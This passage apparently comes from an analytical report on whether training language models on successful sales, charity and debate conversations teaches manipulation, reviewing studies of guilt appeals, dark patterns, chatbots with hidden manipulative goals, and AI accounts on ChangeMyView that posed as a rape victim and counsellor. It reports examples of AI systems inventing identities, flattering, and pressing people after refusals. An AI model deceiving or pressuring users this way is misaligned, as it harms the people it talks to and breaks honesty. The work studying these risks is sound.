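R is 1 for a sale and 0 otherwise. The term R − Q is luck after the turn, and V − average R is the advantage or disadvantage the conversation had before it. If a hesitant customer buys although the seller applied no pressure, the left side is 1 − 0.31 = 0.69. Luck contributes 0.90 and the customer's hesitancy −0.19. The seller's turn contributes −0.02, because hesitant customers buy 12% of the time on average but only 10% of the time without pressure. The whole-chat signal is strongly positive even though the turn slightly reduced the chance of a sale.

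Crediting each turn separately would also fix the scoring of the chat with the invented deadline. *TRACE* (2026) credits each step of an agent's work with the change in estimated value over that step. Suppose the chance of a sale starts at 20%, rises to 45% after the good answer, drops to 25% after the invented deadline and reaches 100% when the customer accepts the trial. The credits are then +25, −20 and +75 points, so the deadline counts against the seller even though the chat ended in a sale. The credits always add up to the final value minus the starting value, so padding the chat with extra turns cannot raise the seller's total.

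Advantage filtering applies this idea to imitation learning. *A Closer Look at Advantage-Filtered Behavioral Cloning in High-Noise Datasets* (Grigsby and Qi, 2021) describes two common versions. A binary filter keeps only the steps with a positive estimated advantage. An exponential filter keeps every step but weights it by e^(βA), where A is the advantage and β sets how strongly the filter favours better steps.

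In the two-customer example, pressing a hesitant customer has an advantage of 15% − 12% = +3 points, and holding back has an advantage of −2. With ready customers, both have an advantage of zero. A perfectly informed binary filter would therefore keep only the 2,000 turns in which sellers pressed hesitant customers, including the 1,700 that didn't lead to a sale. A model that learned from those turns would press every hesitant customer, compared with 50% under ordinary outcome filtering, and the overall sales rate would rise from 31% to 32.5%. An exponential filter has a weaker effect when β is low. The model would press 52% of hesitant customers with β at 10, and 89% with β at 50.

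Advantage filtering thus removes credit for turns that merely accompanied a sale. It would also remove pressure if pressure put hesitant customers off, but it selects more sharply for any pressure that works. It can also learn from failures. In one of Grigsby and Qi's tests with a simulated walking robot, the records contained only poor runs. Plain cloning scored 44 out of 1,000, while the best version of advantage filtering scored 538 by picking out the few good moments and combining them. Similarly, a sales model could learn an effective pressure tactic from a chat that ended without a sale, which an outcome filter would have thrown away.

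All this depends on good estimates of V and Q. If the transcript gave no hint of the customer's type, chats with pressure would appear to end in a sale 18.9% of the time and chats without it 34.5%. The binary filter would then drop every turn with pressure, whereas it keeps only those turns when the type is visible. If the transcript reveals the type only partly, the estimates still mix the effect of a tactic with the effects of anything the transcript leaves out, such as a customer's earlier visit to the shop. Zhang and colleagues make the same point about counselling, where an analyst can control only for circumstances that the records show.

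Noise is also a problem. Grigsby and Qi found that the filter typically rejected more than half of the data, and sometimes 90%, and that many estimates were so close to zero that chance decided whether a step was kept. Li and colleagues get cleaner comparisons by returning to the same point in a task and trying several continuations, but no firm can do that with a real customer. *MICA* (2026) points out that generating matched continuations at every turn of an emotional-support dialogue would make their number grow exponentially, while learned value estimates can accumulate errors over a long conversation.

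The person's next message is an easier clue to obtain. Zhao and colleagues gave an agent's turn extra credit if a simulated customer then confirmed something or supplied requested information, and less if the customer objected or asked for clarification. Compared with training on the final result alone, this raised the average success rate on customer-service tasks from 34.7% to 40.6% for a smaller model and from 42.5% to 52.7% for a larger one. Most of the gain came from telecom tasks. Those tasks had a checkable correct result, but in a sales chat, flattery might immediately draw a pleased reply and earn the extra credit too.

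Hong, Lin and colleagues (2024) ran the closest test on persuasion in *Interactive Dialogue Agents via Reinforcement Learning on Hindsight Regenerations*. They started from 1,017 conversations in which one person asked another to donate up to $2 to Save the Children, and had language models write improved versions. One agent cloned the best quarter of the enlarged set. Another learned from the enlarged set by offline RL, which estimated value within each conversation. With simulated donors, the cloning agent raised an average of $0.51 per conversation and the RL agent $0.85. With 15 real people, the averages were $0.35 and $0.57, but donations varied too much for that gap to mean much.

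Hong and colleagues report that the agents without RL either became "overly aggressive" after a refusal or failed to adapt, and they attribute this to training only on successes. They describe their RL agent as polite and intelligent, but in their sample conversations it also keeps asking after one person says they aren't interested. It tells another person, who has mentioned their family, "I have children of my own".

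## Do manipulative tactics persuade better than honest ones?

Outcome filtering amplifies tactics that correlate with success, so it makes the training data more manipulative only if manipulative tactics succeed more often than honest ones. Whether they do varies by setting. In charity appeals, guilt was associated with fewer donations, but websites that made refusing harder got up to four times as many sign-ups.

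Records of real conversations show which tactics accompany success, and so which ones filtering by outcome would favour. They are weaker evidence of how a tactic affects people, because a persuader may try to make someone feel guilty only once the conversation is going badly. Randomised experiments are better evidence of that, but the main ones tested web pages and chatbots, not human sellers.

### Guilt and matching offers in charity appeals

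Wang, Shi and colleagues (2019), in *Persuasion for Good*, collected 1,017 typed conversations in which one crowd worker asked another to give Save the Children part of their pay for the task. Hong and colleagues built their donation agents from these conversations. Wang and colleagues assigned the two roles at random and gave the persuaders tips and example sentences for various strategies. Afterwards, both people privately entered an amount to give. Of the people asked to donate, 545 (54%) gave something.

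The researchers labelled sentences in 300 of the conversations by strategy, using ten strategies in all, and tested which strategies were associated with donating. Only practical information about how to donate was statistically significant at the 5% level. Emotional appeals, a category that mixed guilt with anger, empathy and storytelling, had almost no association with giving. Even for practical information, the decision to give may have come first, as Wang and colleagues point out, because people who have already decided to give are more likely to ask how. Ten independent tests would also have about a 40% chance of producing at least one significant result by luck if no strategy had any effect.

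Petrova, Sokol and State (2026), in *How Much Does Persuasion Strategy Matter?*, looked at guilt separately. They had three open language models label all 10,600 persuader turns with 41 strategies. According to their main labelling model, 104 conversations contained an appeal to guilt, and 32.7% of those ended in a donation, compared with 56.0% of the others. After correction for the number of tests, guilt was the only strategy associated with significantly less giving. Reciprocity, such as an offer to match the other person's donation, appeared in 72 conversations, 72.2% of which ended in a donation, compared with 52.2% of the rest.

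Guilt has a lift of 0.61, so its share falls from 10.2% of all conversations to 6.2% of successful ones. Reciprocity has a lift of 1.35, so its share rises from 7.1% to 9.5%. A model that faithfully copied the successful conversations would therefore use guilt less often than the crowd workers did.

The guilt labels are not very reliable. The other two models labelled only 35 and 36 conversations as using guilt, and all three agreed on 16. But the gap in donation rates was 23 or 24 percentage points whichever model did the labelling, so it probably does not depend on how one model labels guilt. The donation amounts are less reliable. Petrova and colleagues report an average donation of $2.17, while Wang and colleagues report $0.35 for the same conversations.

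It is harder to tell whether guilt caused the refusals. Petrova and colleagues quote a persuader who asked, "Don't you want to help stop that?", a question people tend to ask after a first refusal. Their example of reciprocity begins with "That's great!", so the other person had apparently already agreed. When they adjusted for the other person's mood and interest, guilt was still associated with 40% lower odds of a donation. But they measured mood across the whole conversation, including the replies to guilt, so we can't tell from the adjustment whether guilt put people off or they were unenthusiastic from the start.

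On a scale from −1 to +1, the next reply averaged +0.02 after guilt and +0.37 after persuasion in general. Petrova and colleagues think this fits psychological reactance, the tendency to resist when someone seems to threaten one's freedom to choose. That is plausible, but guilt might still work on some of the reluctant people who receive most of it, as pressure does on the hesitant mattress customers. Guilt's low overall lift wouldn't show such an effect.

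Reciprocity is not always honest either. An offer to match a donation is a lie if the persuader does not intend to donate, and only 42% of the persuaders gave anything. That figure does not show how many broke a promise, because not all of them made one. But a filter based only on the other person's donation would keep false offers along with real ones.

Threats, pressure, urgency and scarcity, the tactics that worry people about sales, made up only 0.2% of turns in the data. That is about 20 turns, too few to show whether these tactics work. The persuaders were crowd workers following tips, and salespeople on commission might behave quite differently. Broad categories of strategy explained only about 1.5% of the variation in who donated, on a rough statistical measure. Adding the other person's mood and interest raised this to 8.2%.

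Wang and colleagues also found signs that different appeals suit different people, such as a link between emotional appeals and more donations among extroverts. But they tested ten strategies against five personality traits, among other characteristics, and two or three of those 50 combinations would pass the 5% significance threshold by chance. They warn against drawing strong conclusions from these results.

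### Arguments that changed minds

ChangeMyView is a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. If a reply changes the poster's mind, the poster awards it a "delta". A developer could therefore easily filter a large supply of human arguments by whether they changed the poster's mind.

In *Winning Arguments*, Tan, Niculae and colleagues (2016) analysed 18,363 discussions from January 2013 to May 2015. They paired each winning argument with a losing one that answered the same post in similar words, for a total of 3,456 pairs. This let them compare how people argued while holding the subject roughly constant.

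The winning arguments were longer and calmer, and they contained more links, more hedges such as "perhaps", and more words that were not in the original post. When the researchers cut the longer opening reply in each pair to the length of the shorter one, links and calm wording still distinguished the winners, but hedging did not. The winners may have contained more hedges only because they were longer.

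Challengers who had some back-and-forth with the poster succeeded more often, but persisting for longer seemed useless. They had virtually no chance after five replies, and none won a delta in the 129 exchanges with six or more. However, an exchange only gets that long if the earlier replies have failed, so these results may not show that persistence itself is ineffective. Continuing to argue with a willing opponent is also milder than pressing a customer who has said no.

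A model trained on arguments that won deltas would probably learn to write long, calm replies with plenty of links. That may not be true of models trained on demonstrations from other settings, because the forum's rules favour such replies. Posters must explain their views and be open to changing them, and moderators remove low-effort posts, whereas a shop has no such rules for its customers or staff. Tan and colleagues also measured style without checking whether the arguments were true, so a misleading reply with many links could have won too. Some of the success was also unrelated to what people wrote. On posts that drew at least ten challengers, the first two were three times as likely to win as the tenth.

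### High-pressure selling

Marketing researchers have studied high-pressure selling mostly by asking salespeople how they work. Their standard scale contrasts "customer orientation", finding out what customers need and offering products that meet those needs, with "selling orientation", the traditional high-pressure approach.

Jaramillo, Ladik and colleagues (2007) pooled 16 studies with 3,477 respondents in *A meta-analysis of the relationship between sales orientation-customer orientation* and concluded that salespeople perform best when they focus on identifying and meeting the individual customer's needs. This suggests that keeping only successful sales would tend to select the more considerate sellers.

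A later and much larger meta-analysis, *The Good, the Bad, and the Effective* (Goad and Jaramillo, 2014), complicates this. Across 126,790 survey responses, the effect of a selling orientation on performance varied with the type of customer. According to Illinois State University's summary for managers, salespeople performed best when they adapted their approach to the customer, whether they cared more about themselves or about the customer. Adapting can be honest, such as recommending a firmer mattress to a customer with a sore back, or manipulative, such as inventing a deadline when a customer hesitates.

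These studies are large, but they are a poor guide to what an outcome filter would do. A salesperson who claims to put customers first may also claim to sell well. Across 155 samples totaling more than 31,000 salespeople, customer orientation raised only self-rated performance, while adaptive selling also raised managers' ratings and objective results. The surveys also describe people's general habits, whereas lift depends on what happened in each conversation. A pushy seller might close most of her sales in the conversations where she doesn't push.

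None of these results cover flattery as a separate tactic. People tend to like chatbots that agree with them, so flattery might earn good ratings, but it wouldn't necessarily lead to more sales.

### Websites that make refusing hard

Research on "dark patterns" provides better evidence that manipulation can work. Dark patterns are website designs that confuse people, make it hard for them to express what they want, or manipulate them into particular choices. In *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns*, Luguri and Strahilevitz (2021) tested such designs by offering people a data protection and identity theft prevention plan. A control group saw a plain offer, while other groups saw mild or aggressive dark patterns designed to make them accept.

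Strahilevitz (2022) presented the results to California's privacy regulator. The last column of the table counts everyone who abandoned the experiment as having refused.

| Design | Accepted the plan | Accepted, with drop-outs as refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 11% | 11% |
| Mild dark pattern | 26% | 25% |
| Aggressive dark pattern | 42% | 37% |

Every design in the experiment presented the same offer, so the difference in acceptance is hard to attribute to better reasons for buying. Suppose a firm showed each of the three designs to a third of its customers and kept only the records of those who accepted. At the acceptance rates in the last column, the aggressive design would make up 51% of the kept records and the plain design 15%.

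The mild design would still make up about a third of the kept records, because its success rate is close to the average for the three. But if the firm used only the plain and mild designs, the mild one's share would rise from 50% before filtering to 69% after it. A tactic's lift depends on what else is in the data, so if a firm bans its most aggressive practices, outcome filtering may start to select for the milder ones.

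The gap between 42% and 37% implies that roughly one in eight people shown the aggressive design left before the end, while very few left the other two groups. Luguri and Strahilevitz also asked people about their mood, how free they had felt to refuse, and whether they would take part in a follow-up by the same team. They report a strong backlash against the aggressive design but none against the mild one. The mild design therefore seems more troubling for outcome filtering, because it more than doubled acceptance and a firm that watched for angry customers would have had little reason to drop it. Less educated people were also more susceptible to the mild design, which is another reason to check results separately for different kinds of customer.

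Some dark patterns have little effect. *Dark patterns in online shopping* describes an experiment in which people consented to data collection at the same rate whether the request blocked the page until they answered or appeared in a banner they could ignore.

A seller in a chat also has less control than a web designer, who decides which buttons exist and how many screens a person must go through to refuse. The customer in a chat can type "no" at any time or close the window. The closest equivalents to missing buttons and extra screens are probably never mentioning that the customer can decline and asking again after a refusal. The experiments are therefore better evidence about pressure than about flattery or lies.

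### Chatbots with a hidden goal

Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Puppet Master*, studied conversations in which people asked a chatbot for everyday advice. Each of the 1,035 participants, from the United States and Britain, picked a question, such as whether to start investing. They first rated, from 0 to 100, their belief in a related statement, for example that investing more money is generally beneficial even when the investments are risky. They then exchanged five to ten rounds of messages with OpenAI's GPT-4o and rated the statement again.

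The researchers randomly assigned people to six conditions. In four, the chatbot had a hidden goal that was either harmful or beneficial to the user, and it either did or did not tailor its replies to the user's personal profile. At each turn, these chatbots received three manipulative tactics from a list that included guilt, flattery and scarcity, and could use one or none. In the other two conditions, the chatbot had no hidden goal and gave balanced advice, again with or without the profile.

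Beliefs moved by an average of 15.7 points, counting shifts in either direction. In a smaller repeat with 115 people and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, the average was 15.8. People whose chatbot had a harmful goal had about twice the odds of moving towards the harmful belief, but Shen and colleagues do not say who these people were compared with. They also do not report the average change in each condition, so the study cannot be used to estimate how much further the manipulative chatbots moved people than the neutral ones did.

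None of the chatbots tried to persuade people honestly. The ones with beneficial goals had the same list of manipulative tactics, and the neutral ones were not trying to persuade anyone. The doubled odds may therefore come from the chatbot having a goal rather than from the tactics. Shen and colleagues cite an experiment by Sabour and colleagues (2025) that supports this reading. In that experiment, a hidden goal alone shifted participants towards harmful options in financial and emotional decisions nearly as effectively as a hidden goal with explicit psychological strategies.

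The Google DeepMind experiments come closer to the right comparison because they tested a hidden goal with and without instructions to manipulate. The instructions helped in finance but hardly at all on public policy. Akbulut and colleagues found AI manipulation most effective in finance and least effective in health. They suspect that the health result is partly due to the control group's information cards, which were labeled as focus-group reviews and may have been unusually persuasive. They conclude that a test in one domain is not enough to judge the risk in another. The same outcome filter could therefore promote manipulation in an investment firm's chats and leave it unchanged in a clinic's.

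Shen and colleagues also tested whether conversations with more recognisable manipulation changed beliefs more. They used GPT-4o to apply four earlier detection methods to all 1,035 conversations. The yes-or-no measures of manipulation had almost no correlation with the size of the belief change (between −0.02 and 0.04). A general rating of persuasiveness had a slightly stronger correlation, at 0.14. If a developer kept only the conversations that changed beliefs most, the share with detectable manipulation would barely change.

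This is weak evidence that manipulation makes no difference. Two trained people who labelled a sample of turns chose the same tactic only 55% of the time, and labelling errors tend to pull correlations towards zero. The analysis also ignored direction, so a chatbot that annoyed someone into moving 20 points away from its goal counted as much as one that moved someone 20 points towards it. A firm selecting by outcome would keep only the second conversation.

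Lies need separate treatment because a person who believes a lie has no reason to feel pushed. A false guarantee probably persuades a mattress customer about as well as a true one, at least until the mattress breaks. Shen and colleagues cite Danry and colleagues (2025), who found that deceptive explanations by language models changed people's beliefs about misinformation more often than honest ones did. In another experiment with machine-written arguments, however, telling a model to fabricate did not make it more persuasive.

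### After the sale

The experiments and conversation records above measure success within minutes or, on the forum, by the end of a discussion. They don't show whether people later cancelled, complained or stopped trusting the persuader, and those outcomes could change which tactics a filter favours.

In the 300 conversations that Wang and colleagues labelled, 236 people agreed to donate. When they entered an amount in private, 88 gave nothing and another 22 gave less than they had promised. A developer who labelled the conversations by what people said would count all 236 as successes. A firm could overcount its sales in the same way if it treated "I'll order tonight" as a sale without checking its order records.

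Waiting longer before labelling would help, but the later harm has to be large to reverse the effect of a filter. In the first mattress example, 30% of chats with pressure led to a sale, compared with 20% of the others, and pressure had a lift of 1.43. Suppose that 20% of the pressured buyers return the mattress, compared with 5% of the other buyers. Pressure still has a lift of 1.23 among sales that last. Its lift drops below 1 only if more than about 37% of the pressured buyers return the mattress. The length of the wait also matters, because if the firm gives customers 100 nights to change their minds, a label applied after 30 days will miss many of the returns.

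Losing a customer's trust costs a firm more when that customer would have bought again. People rarely buy mattresses, so a firm that deceives a mattress buyer may not lose another sale for ten years. But suppose a firm sells contact lenses every month, and its honest chats win a first order 20% of the time, with each new customer then placing ten more orders. Suppose pressure wins a first order 30% of the time, but those customers place only five more. Per 100 chats, honesty would bring in 220 orders and pressure 180. Filtering chats by first orders would therefore favour pressure, while weighting each chat by its total orders would favour honesty.

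Even if the firm waits a long time before measuring outcomes, it will miss some of the harm. When a customer refuses, leaves angry and tells friends to shop elsewhere, the chat counts as one failed sale, just like a polite refusal, and the filter discards both. The people who abandoned the aggressive website design would also be missing from the firm's training data, along with any evidence of why they left.

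The table compares the evidence by tactic. "No data" in the column for later effects means the study measured only the immediate result.

| Tactic | Setting | Immediate success | Later effect | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appeals to guilt | Charity conversations | Lower: 32.7% donated, against 56.0% without guilt | No data | Moderate for the association, weak for cause |
| Reciprocity, such as matching offers | Charity conversations | Higher: 72.2% donated, against 52.2% without it | No data | Weak for cause, since offers may follow agreement |
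| Threats, urgency and scarcity | Charity conversations | Too rare to tell | No data | None |
| Calm wording and links | ChangeMyView | More common in winning arguments | No data | Good for the association, but on a forum that favours reasons |
| Arguing on past five replies | ChangeMyView | Almost never wins | No data | Weak for cause, since easy cases end sooner |
| High-pressure selling | Sales jobs | Varies with the type of customer | No data | Large surveys, but mostly of salespeople's own accounts |
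| Mild dark pattern | Online sign-up | Higher: 26%, against 11% for a plain offer | No backlash at the time; no long-term data | Strong for sign-ups, indirect for conversations |
| Aggressive dark pattern | Online sign-up | Higher: 42%, or 37% with drop-outs as refusals, against 11% | Strong backlash at the time; no long-term data | Strong for sign-ups, indirect for conversations |
| Hidden harmful goal with manipulative tactics | Advice from a chatbot | About twice the odds of moving towards the harmful belief | No data | Randomised, but without an honest persuader for comparison |
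| Instructions to manipulate, added to a hidden goal | Chatbots on policy and finance | Little difference on policy, stronger effect in finance | No data | Strong for the settings tested |
| Flattery | Advice from a chatbot | No separate result | No data | None |

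## What happened when models were trained on conversations in which people succeeded?

Developers have trained models on successful human conversations in online debate, customer support and online shopping. The debating model changed fewer minds than models without that training. The support assistant made customers friendlier. The sales agent sold more, and auditors found almost no pressure tactics in its chats. However, none of these projects included a second model trained on randomly chosen conversations, so we can't tell how much the selection contributed to these results.

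### Arguments that had changed a mind

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly posted AI-written comments on ChangeMyView, the forum where posters award a delta to a reply that changes their mind. They summarised the results in *Can AI Change Your View?*, an extended abstract they circulated anonymously.

The researchers assigned each post at random to one of three groups. In the first, replies came from a version of GPT-4o fine-tuned on comments that had earned deltas before the experiment, which is a form of outcome filtering. In the second, untuned models saw only the post. In the third, they also received the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and political leaning, which another model had guessed from the poster's earlier activity.

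| Who wrote the reply | Replies that earned a delta | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Untuned models with personal data | 18.0% | 13–25% |
| Untuned models | 16.8% | 12–23% |
| GPT-4o fine-tuned on winning comments | 9.0% | 5–14% |
| Human commenters | 2.7% | 2–3% |

The figures for the models cover 478 posts. The researchers had commented on 1,061, but they left out posts that later disappeared from the forum.

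The fine-tuned model earned deltas about three times as often as human commenters, but only about half as often as the untuned models. If the three groups were about the same size, the fine-tuned model earned roughly 14 deltas and the untuned models without personal data earned roughly 27. That gap is about two standard errors, so it is probably not just luck.

Training on successful human comments may simply have made GPT-4o argue more like a person. Few human comments win a delta, so keeping only the winners is very selective, and a tactic's lift could in principle reach 37. But people still wrote the winning comments, and the untuned models may already have argued better than those people.

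The experiment can't confirm this, because the groups differed in more than their training. The untuned models were a mixture of GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B, while the only fine-tuned model was GPT-4o. Part of the gap could be due to Claude or Llama arguing better than GPT-4o. A fair test would have needed a group of replies from untuned GPT-4o alone, and preferably another from GPT-4o fine-tuned on comments picked at random.

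The researchers also generated 16 drafts for each post and had another language model choose one in a knockout tournament, a step the human commenters did not have. The selection may have favored the untuned models' polished style over the forum's casual style, or there may have been more variety to choose from when the drafts came from several models.

The tournament also makes it hard to learn about tactics from the comments posted on the forum. Suppose a model invents a personal story in 10% of its drafts and the judge always prefers a draft with a story. At least one of the 16 drafts will contain a story 81% of the time, so 81% of the posted comments will contain one, and a rare habit will look like the model's normal way of arguing.

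### Can the invented identities be traced to the fine-tuned model?

In *META*, the forum's moderators (CMV Mod Team, 2025) reported that the accounts had posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, among others. In *How Far Did They Go?*, Jaidka and Ahmed (2026) used a language model to label the 1,532 comments in the public archive. In 657 of them (42.9%), the account claimed an identity in the first person, such as a profession or an experience of trauma. More broadly, 64.7% of the comments appealed to personal experience. These claims were invented, since a model has no profession or past. Jaidka and Ahmed checked 100 of the identity labels by hand and found no systematic errors.

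The archive doesn't record which group a comment belonged to, so it's unclear how many of these comments came from the fine-tuned model. If most of them did, they would be striking evidence about outcome filtering. The Decoder, a technology news site, wrote that the invented identities were "apparently" part of the condition with personal data. That is plausible, since a model told it is addressing a young conservative might pose as one, but it can't be confirmed from the archive.

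The identity claims seem to have come from more than one group. Random assignment should have put about a third of the posts in each group. More than a third of the comments claimed an identity, so even if every comment from one group did so, some of the claims must have come from another. This argument isn't conclusive, because the archive covers 1,515 discussion threads but the abstract mentions only 1,061 posts, and the remaining threads may not have been split evenly.

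The accounts also claimed personal experience more often than people on the forum seem to. Jaidka and Ahmed cite earlier work in which most human counter-arguments contained no appeal to authority, including appeals to personal experience. A model that copied average comments would therefore not have produced this many claims. Selection by deltas might explain them, if personal stories earn deltas more often than other replies. The judge's preferences might also explain them. The instructions might too, since Jaidka and Ahmed report that the researchers told at least some of the models to disregard ethical implications. The human figures come from other threads and separate studies, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

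The moderators filed an ethics complaint over the use of unwitting participants. The researchers argued that the subject was important enough to justify breaking the forum's rules. The university told the moderators that it had formally warned the principal investigator, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns*.

### True sentences that become false when a model copies them

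Even honest human records can teach a model to invent identities. When a nurse writes "I see this on my ward every week", she gives the reader a good reason to trust her. A model that learns to write the same sentence in a similar debate makes a false claim, although nobody in its training data lied. Imitation can cause this even without an outcome filter. Process-based filtering could also miss the problem, because a reviewer who asked only whether the nurse had behaved well would keep her comment.

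In an early example, *Refine and Imitate* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2020), a charity chatbot was trained on the Save the Children conversations that Wang and colleagues had collected, including those that ended without a donation. In one sample conversation, the chatbot writes, "I've seen a lot of kids who have grown up in developing countries", which a crowd worker could have written truthfully but is false coming from a chatbot.

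Shi and colleagues also improved the chatbot without selecting by outcome. An expert held ten conversations with it, saw ten possible replies at each turn and marked all the acceptable ones. The researchers trained a classifier on these choices, without any record of who had donated, and used it to pick the chatbot's replies. The average donation rose from $0.38 to $0.62, and the share of people who gave rose from 57% to 72%. The expert's judgement seems to have made the chatbot more persuasive, but only 50 people talked to each version, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

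Reinforcement learning rewarded another version for matching the human replies and for using recognised persuasion strategies. In a sample conversation, it keeps appealing to a user who has just started a job and says they can't give "right now", and the user eventually offers 50 cents. Shi and colleagues present this conversation as a success and fault the version without reinforcement learning because it "didn't try hard to persuade" after a refusal. A developer who also wants a model to keep persuading after a refusal may reward persistence deliberately, so persistence alone doesn't show that the training conversations were selected by outcome.

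People who chat with customers also never introduce themselves as machines, so a model that copies them will tend to pass as human unless its developer trains it otherwise. That omission can be profitable. In Luo and colleagues' (2019) experiment on loan renewals, which Tannenbaum cites, telling customers at the start that they were dealing with a chatbot cut purchases by more than 79.7%. If a lender had equal numbers of chats with and without that disclosure and kept only those that ended in a sale, at least 83% of the kept chats would lack the disclosure.

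The source of the conversations also matters. In *Incivility and Rigidity*, Churina and Jaidka (2024) fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on posts from ChangeMyView and on uncivil Twitter replies to members of the US Congress. Training on the forum's posts produced safer but more rigid arguments, while training across both platforms made the tone more hostile. Instructions in the prompt reduced personal attacks but did not fully offset the effect of the training data. The study compared sources of text, not successful and unsuccessful posts, but it suggests that a developer could mistake a forum's general style for an effect of selecting posts that won deltas.

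### A support assistant trained on good outcomes

In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023) studied an assistant that suggests replies to customer-support staff. Their data cover 5,172 workers, most of them in the Philippines, who answer technical questions from small businesses by chat for a large American software company. The workers can use, edit or ignore each suggestion.

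The assistant's developer fine-tuned a GPT model on the company's past conversations, labelled with outcomes such as whether the worker had solved the problem and how long it took. The developer also flagged conversations by workers the company considered top performers. Selecting by worker averages out the luck in single conversations, but it can still include the best workers' habits that don't help them succeed.

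The developer also trained the assistant to favour replies that expressed empathy, pointed to the right technical documents and avoided unprofessional language. These criteria describe how a worker should behave, whatever the result. Any good or bad habits in the assistant could therefore come from the outcome labels, the choice of workers or this extra training.

The company introduced the assistant gradually, which let Brynjolfsson and colleagues compare workers who already had it with workers who did not. Workers with the assistant resolved 15% more problems per hour. Most of the gain came from speed. The share of chats that ended in a resolution rose by 1.3 percentage points from 82%, which was not statistically significant. Customers' willingness to recommend the worker did not change.

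However, customers became more pleasant. The average tone of their messages rose by 0.18 on a scale from −1 to +1, about half a standard deviation. Requests for a manager, which customers made in roughly 6% of chats before the assistant was introduced, fell by almost a quarter.

These results could reflect quicker answers, clearer English or more sympathy, which the assistant was designed to provide or seems to have improved. They could also reflect some harmless flattery. Brynjolfsson and colleagues illustrate good support with an imagined worker who reassures an embarrassed customer and adds, "I always forget to check that too!" That may be true of a human worker, but suggesting such a reply invites workers to say it whether or not it is true. The study measured tone and results, so it can't show whether such small untruths became more common.

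Customers might also have asked for a manager less often because workers had become better at discouraging them. That is less likely, since customers were about as satisfied as before and workers solved at least as many of their problems.

The gains went mainly to less skilled workers, with those in the lowest fifth improving by 36%. Among the most skilled, resolution rates and customer satisfaction fell slightly. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that the assistant passed on the habits of the best workers, and weaker workers' writing became more like that of stronger ones. The suggestions may have distracted the best workers or offered them a tempting shortcut.

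The developer kept training later versions on top workers' conversations, which by then included some text from the assistant. The company was therefore moving from selected human conversations towards repeated selection. Workers still decided what to send, and they followed 38% of the assistant's suggestions on average. Brynjolfsson and colleagues, who were looking at productivity, saw no sign of decline, since later versions produced similar gains in their first month of use to earlier ones.

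Manipulation should help less in customer support than in sales because the customer and the company usually both want the problem fixed. Flattering a customer who can't log in doesn't restore their access, and a worker who falsely says that the problem is fixed will probably hear from the customer again. Deception should therefore have a low lift in support records if the company waits long enough to see whether the problem returns.

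A customer may be better off refusing a sale, but the company records the refusal as a failure. Some support chats have the same conflict, such as when a customer wants a refund or tries to cancel a subscription and the company might count the chat as a success if the customer gives up. An assistant trained on those chats could learn to wear people down, even if one trained on chats about password problems would not.

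### A sales agent trained on customers' reactions

Tannenbaum reports the largest test on sales in *Selling in the Wild* (October 2026). He is an interested party, as the founder and chief executive of the company that operates Javo, the agent tested. He states that no independent statistician reviewed the work, and he does not claim outside ethics approval.

The company first trained Qwen3-32B, an open model, to imitate seller turns from its collection of commercial conversations. It then used preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of responses to make the better one more likely. It built 190,000 pairs of seller turns from similar points in different conversations. In each pair, the preferred turn came before a customer said they would buy, made a booking or became a sales lead, while the other came before the conversation stalled or the customer left.

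Unlike the mattress firm's filter, this method also uses failures, so training can make the model less likely to produce losing turns. Because the two turns come from similar points, an easy customer should distort the comparison less, at least where the transcript shows what kind of customer it is. But the method counts a statement of intent as progress, and as in the charity conversations, people may not do what they said they would.

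A further 34,000 examples taught the model to avoid discounts that a shop had not authorised and claims that the catalogue did not support, to admit to being an AI, and to pass a customer to a person on request.

From May to September 2026, the company ran a trial on 100 websites with 14.8 million visitors. It randomly assigned visitors to Javo, an agent based on OpenAI's GPT-5.2, or no agent. On 20 of the sites, some visitors could chat with the usual human staff. Among people who chatted, the share who bought, booked or became a qualified lead was 21.6% higher with Javo than with the GPT-5.2 agent. The share was nearly the same with Javo (11.26%) as with the human staff (11.20%).

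Some of the extra sales may well have come from ordinary skill. Javo asked about customers' needs before recommending anything in 82% of conversations, compared with 61% for the GPT-5.2 agent and 81% for human staff. It also resolved objections more often than the GPT-5.2 agent. It proposed a concrete next step, such as adding an item to the basket, in 88% of conversations, compared with 68% for the GPT-5.2 agent and 78% for the staff. Such a proposal becomes pressure if the customer has already declined.

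The company also checked for harm, and Javo did at least as well as the comparison on every measure.

| Measure | Javo | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure tactics, share of audited turns | 0.01% | 0.05% (GPT-5.2 agent) |
| Unsupported claims, share of audited turns | 0.15% | 0.56% (GPT-5.2 agent) |
| Orders returned | 4.0% | 4.1% (no agent) |
| Bookings cancelled | 11.9% | 12.2% (no agent) |
| Complaints per 1,000 visitors | 0.18 | 0.20 (no agent) |

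The difference in pressure tactics is based on very few cases. Auditors read a sample of about 2,000 conversations from each agent, plus any that a monitor or a complaint had flagged. A typical conversation had eight messages with Javo and six with the GPT-5.2 agent. If the agent wrote half of them, the samples contained about 8,000 and 6,000 agent turns, and the percentages correspond to about one instance of pressure for Javo and three for the other agent. Even if both agents used pressure equally often, a split at least this favourable to Javo would occur about one time in five. The difference in unsupported claims is much more reliable, with roughly 12 instances for Javo and 34 for the other agent.

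The audit also defined pressure narrowly, and the reported figure covers only false scarcity, false urgency and invented evidence of popularity. The auditors' instructions have no label for flattery. They include a separate label for pushing on after a clear refusal, but Tannenbaum doesn't report that result separately.

Auditors also read about 1,000 conversations with human staff, but the results do not include the staff's rates of pressure or false claims. Those rates would have been useful because, if the staff used pressure more often than Javo, the company could argue that its training did not simply reproduce salespeople's bad habits.

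The return and complaint figures don't isolate the agent's behaviour very well either. The complaint rate covers all visitors, but only about 8% of them chatted with Javo. If chatting with Javo had doubled a visitor's chance of complaining, the overall rate would have risen only from 0.20 to about 0.22 per 1,000, well within the study's safety margin of 0.05. Returns are more informative because the company calculated them per order, but a customer can regret a purchase without returning it. The trial did not track repeat purchases, which might have revealed a loss of trust.

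### What the constraint examples hide

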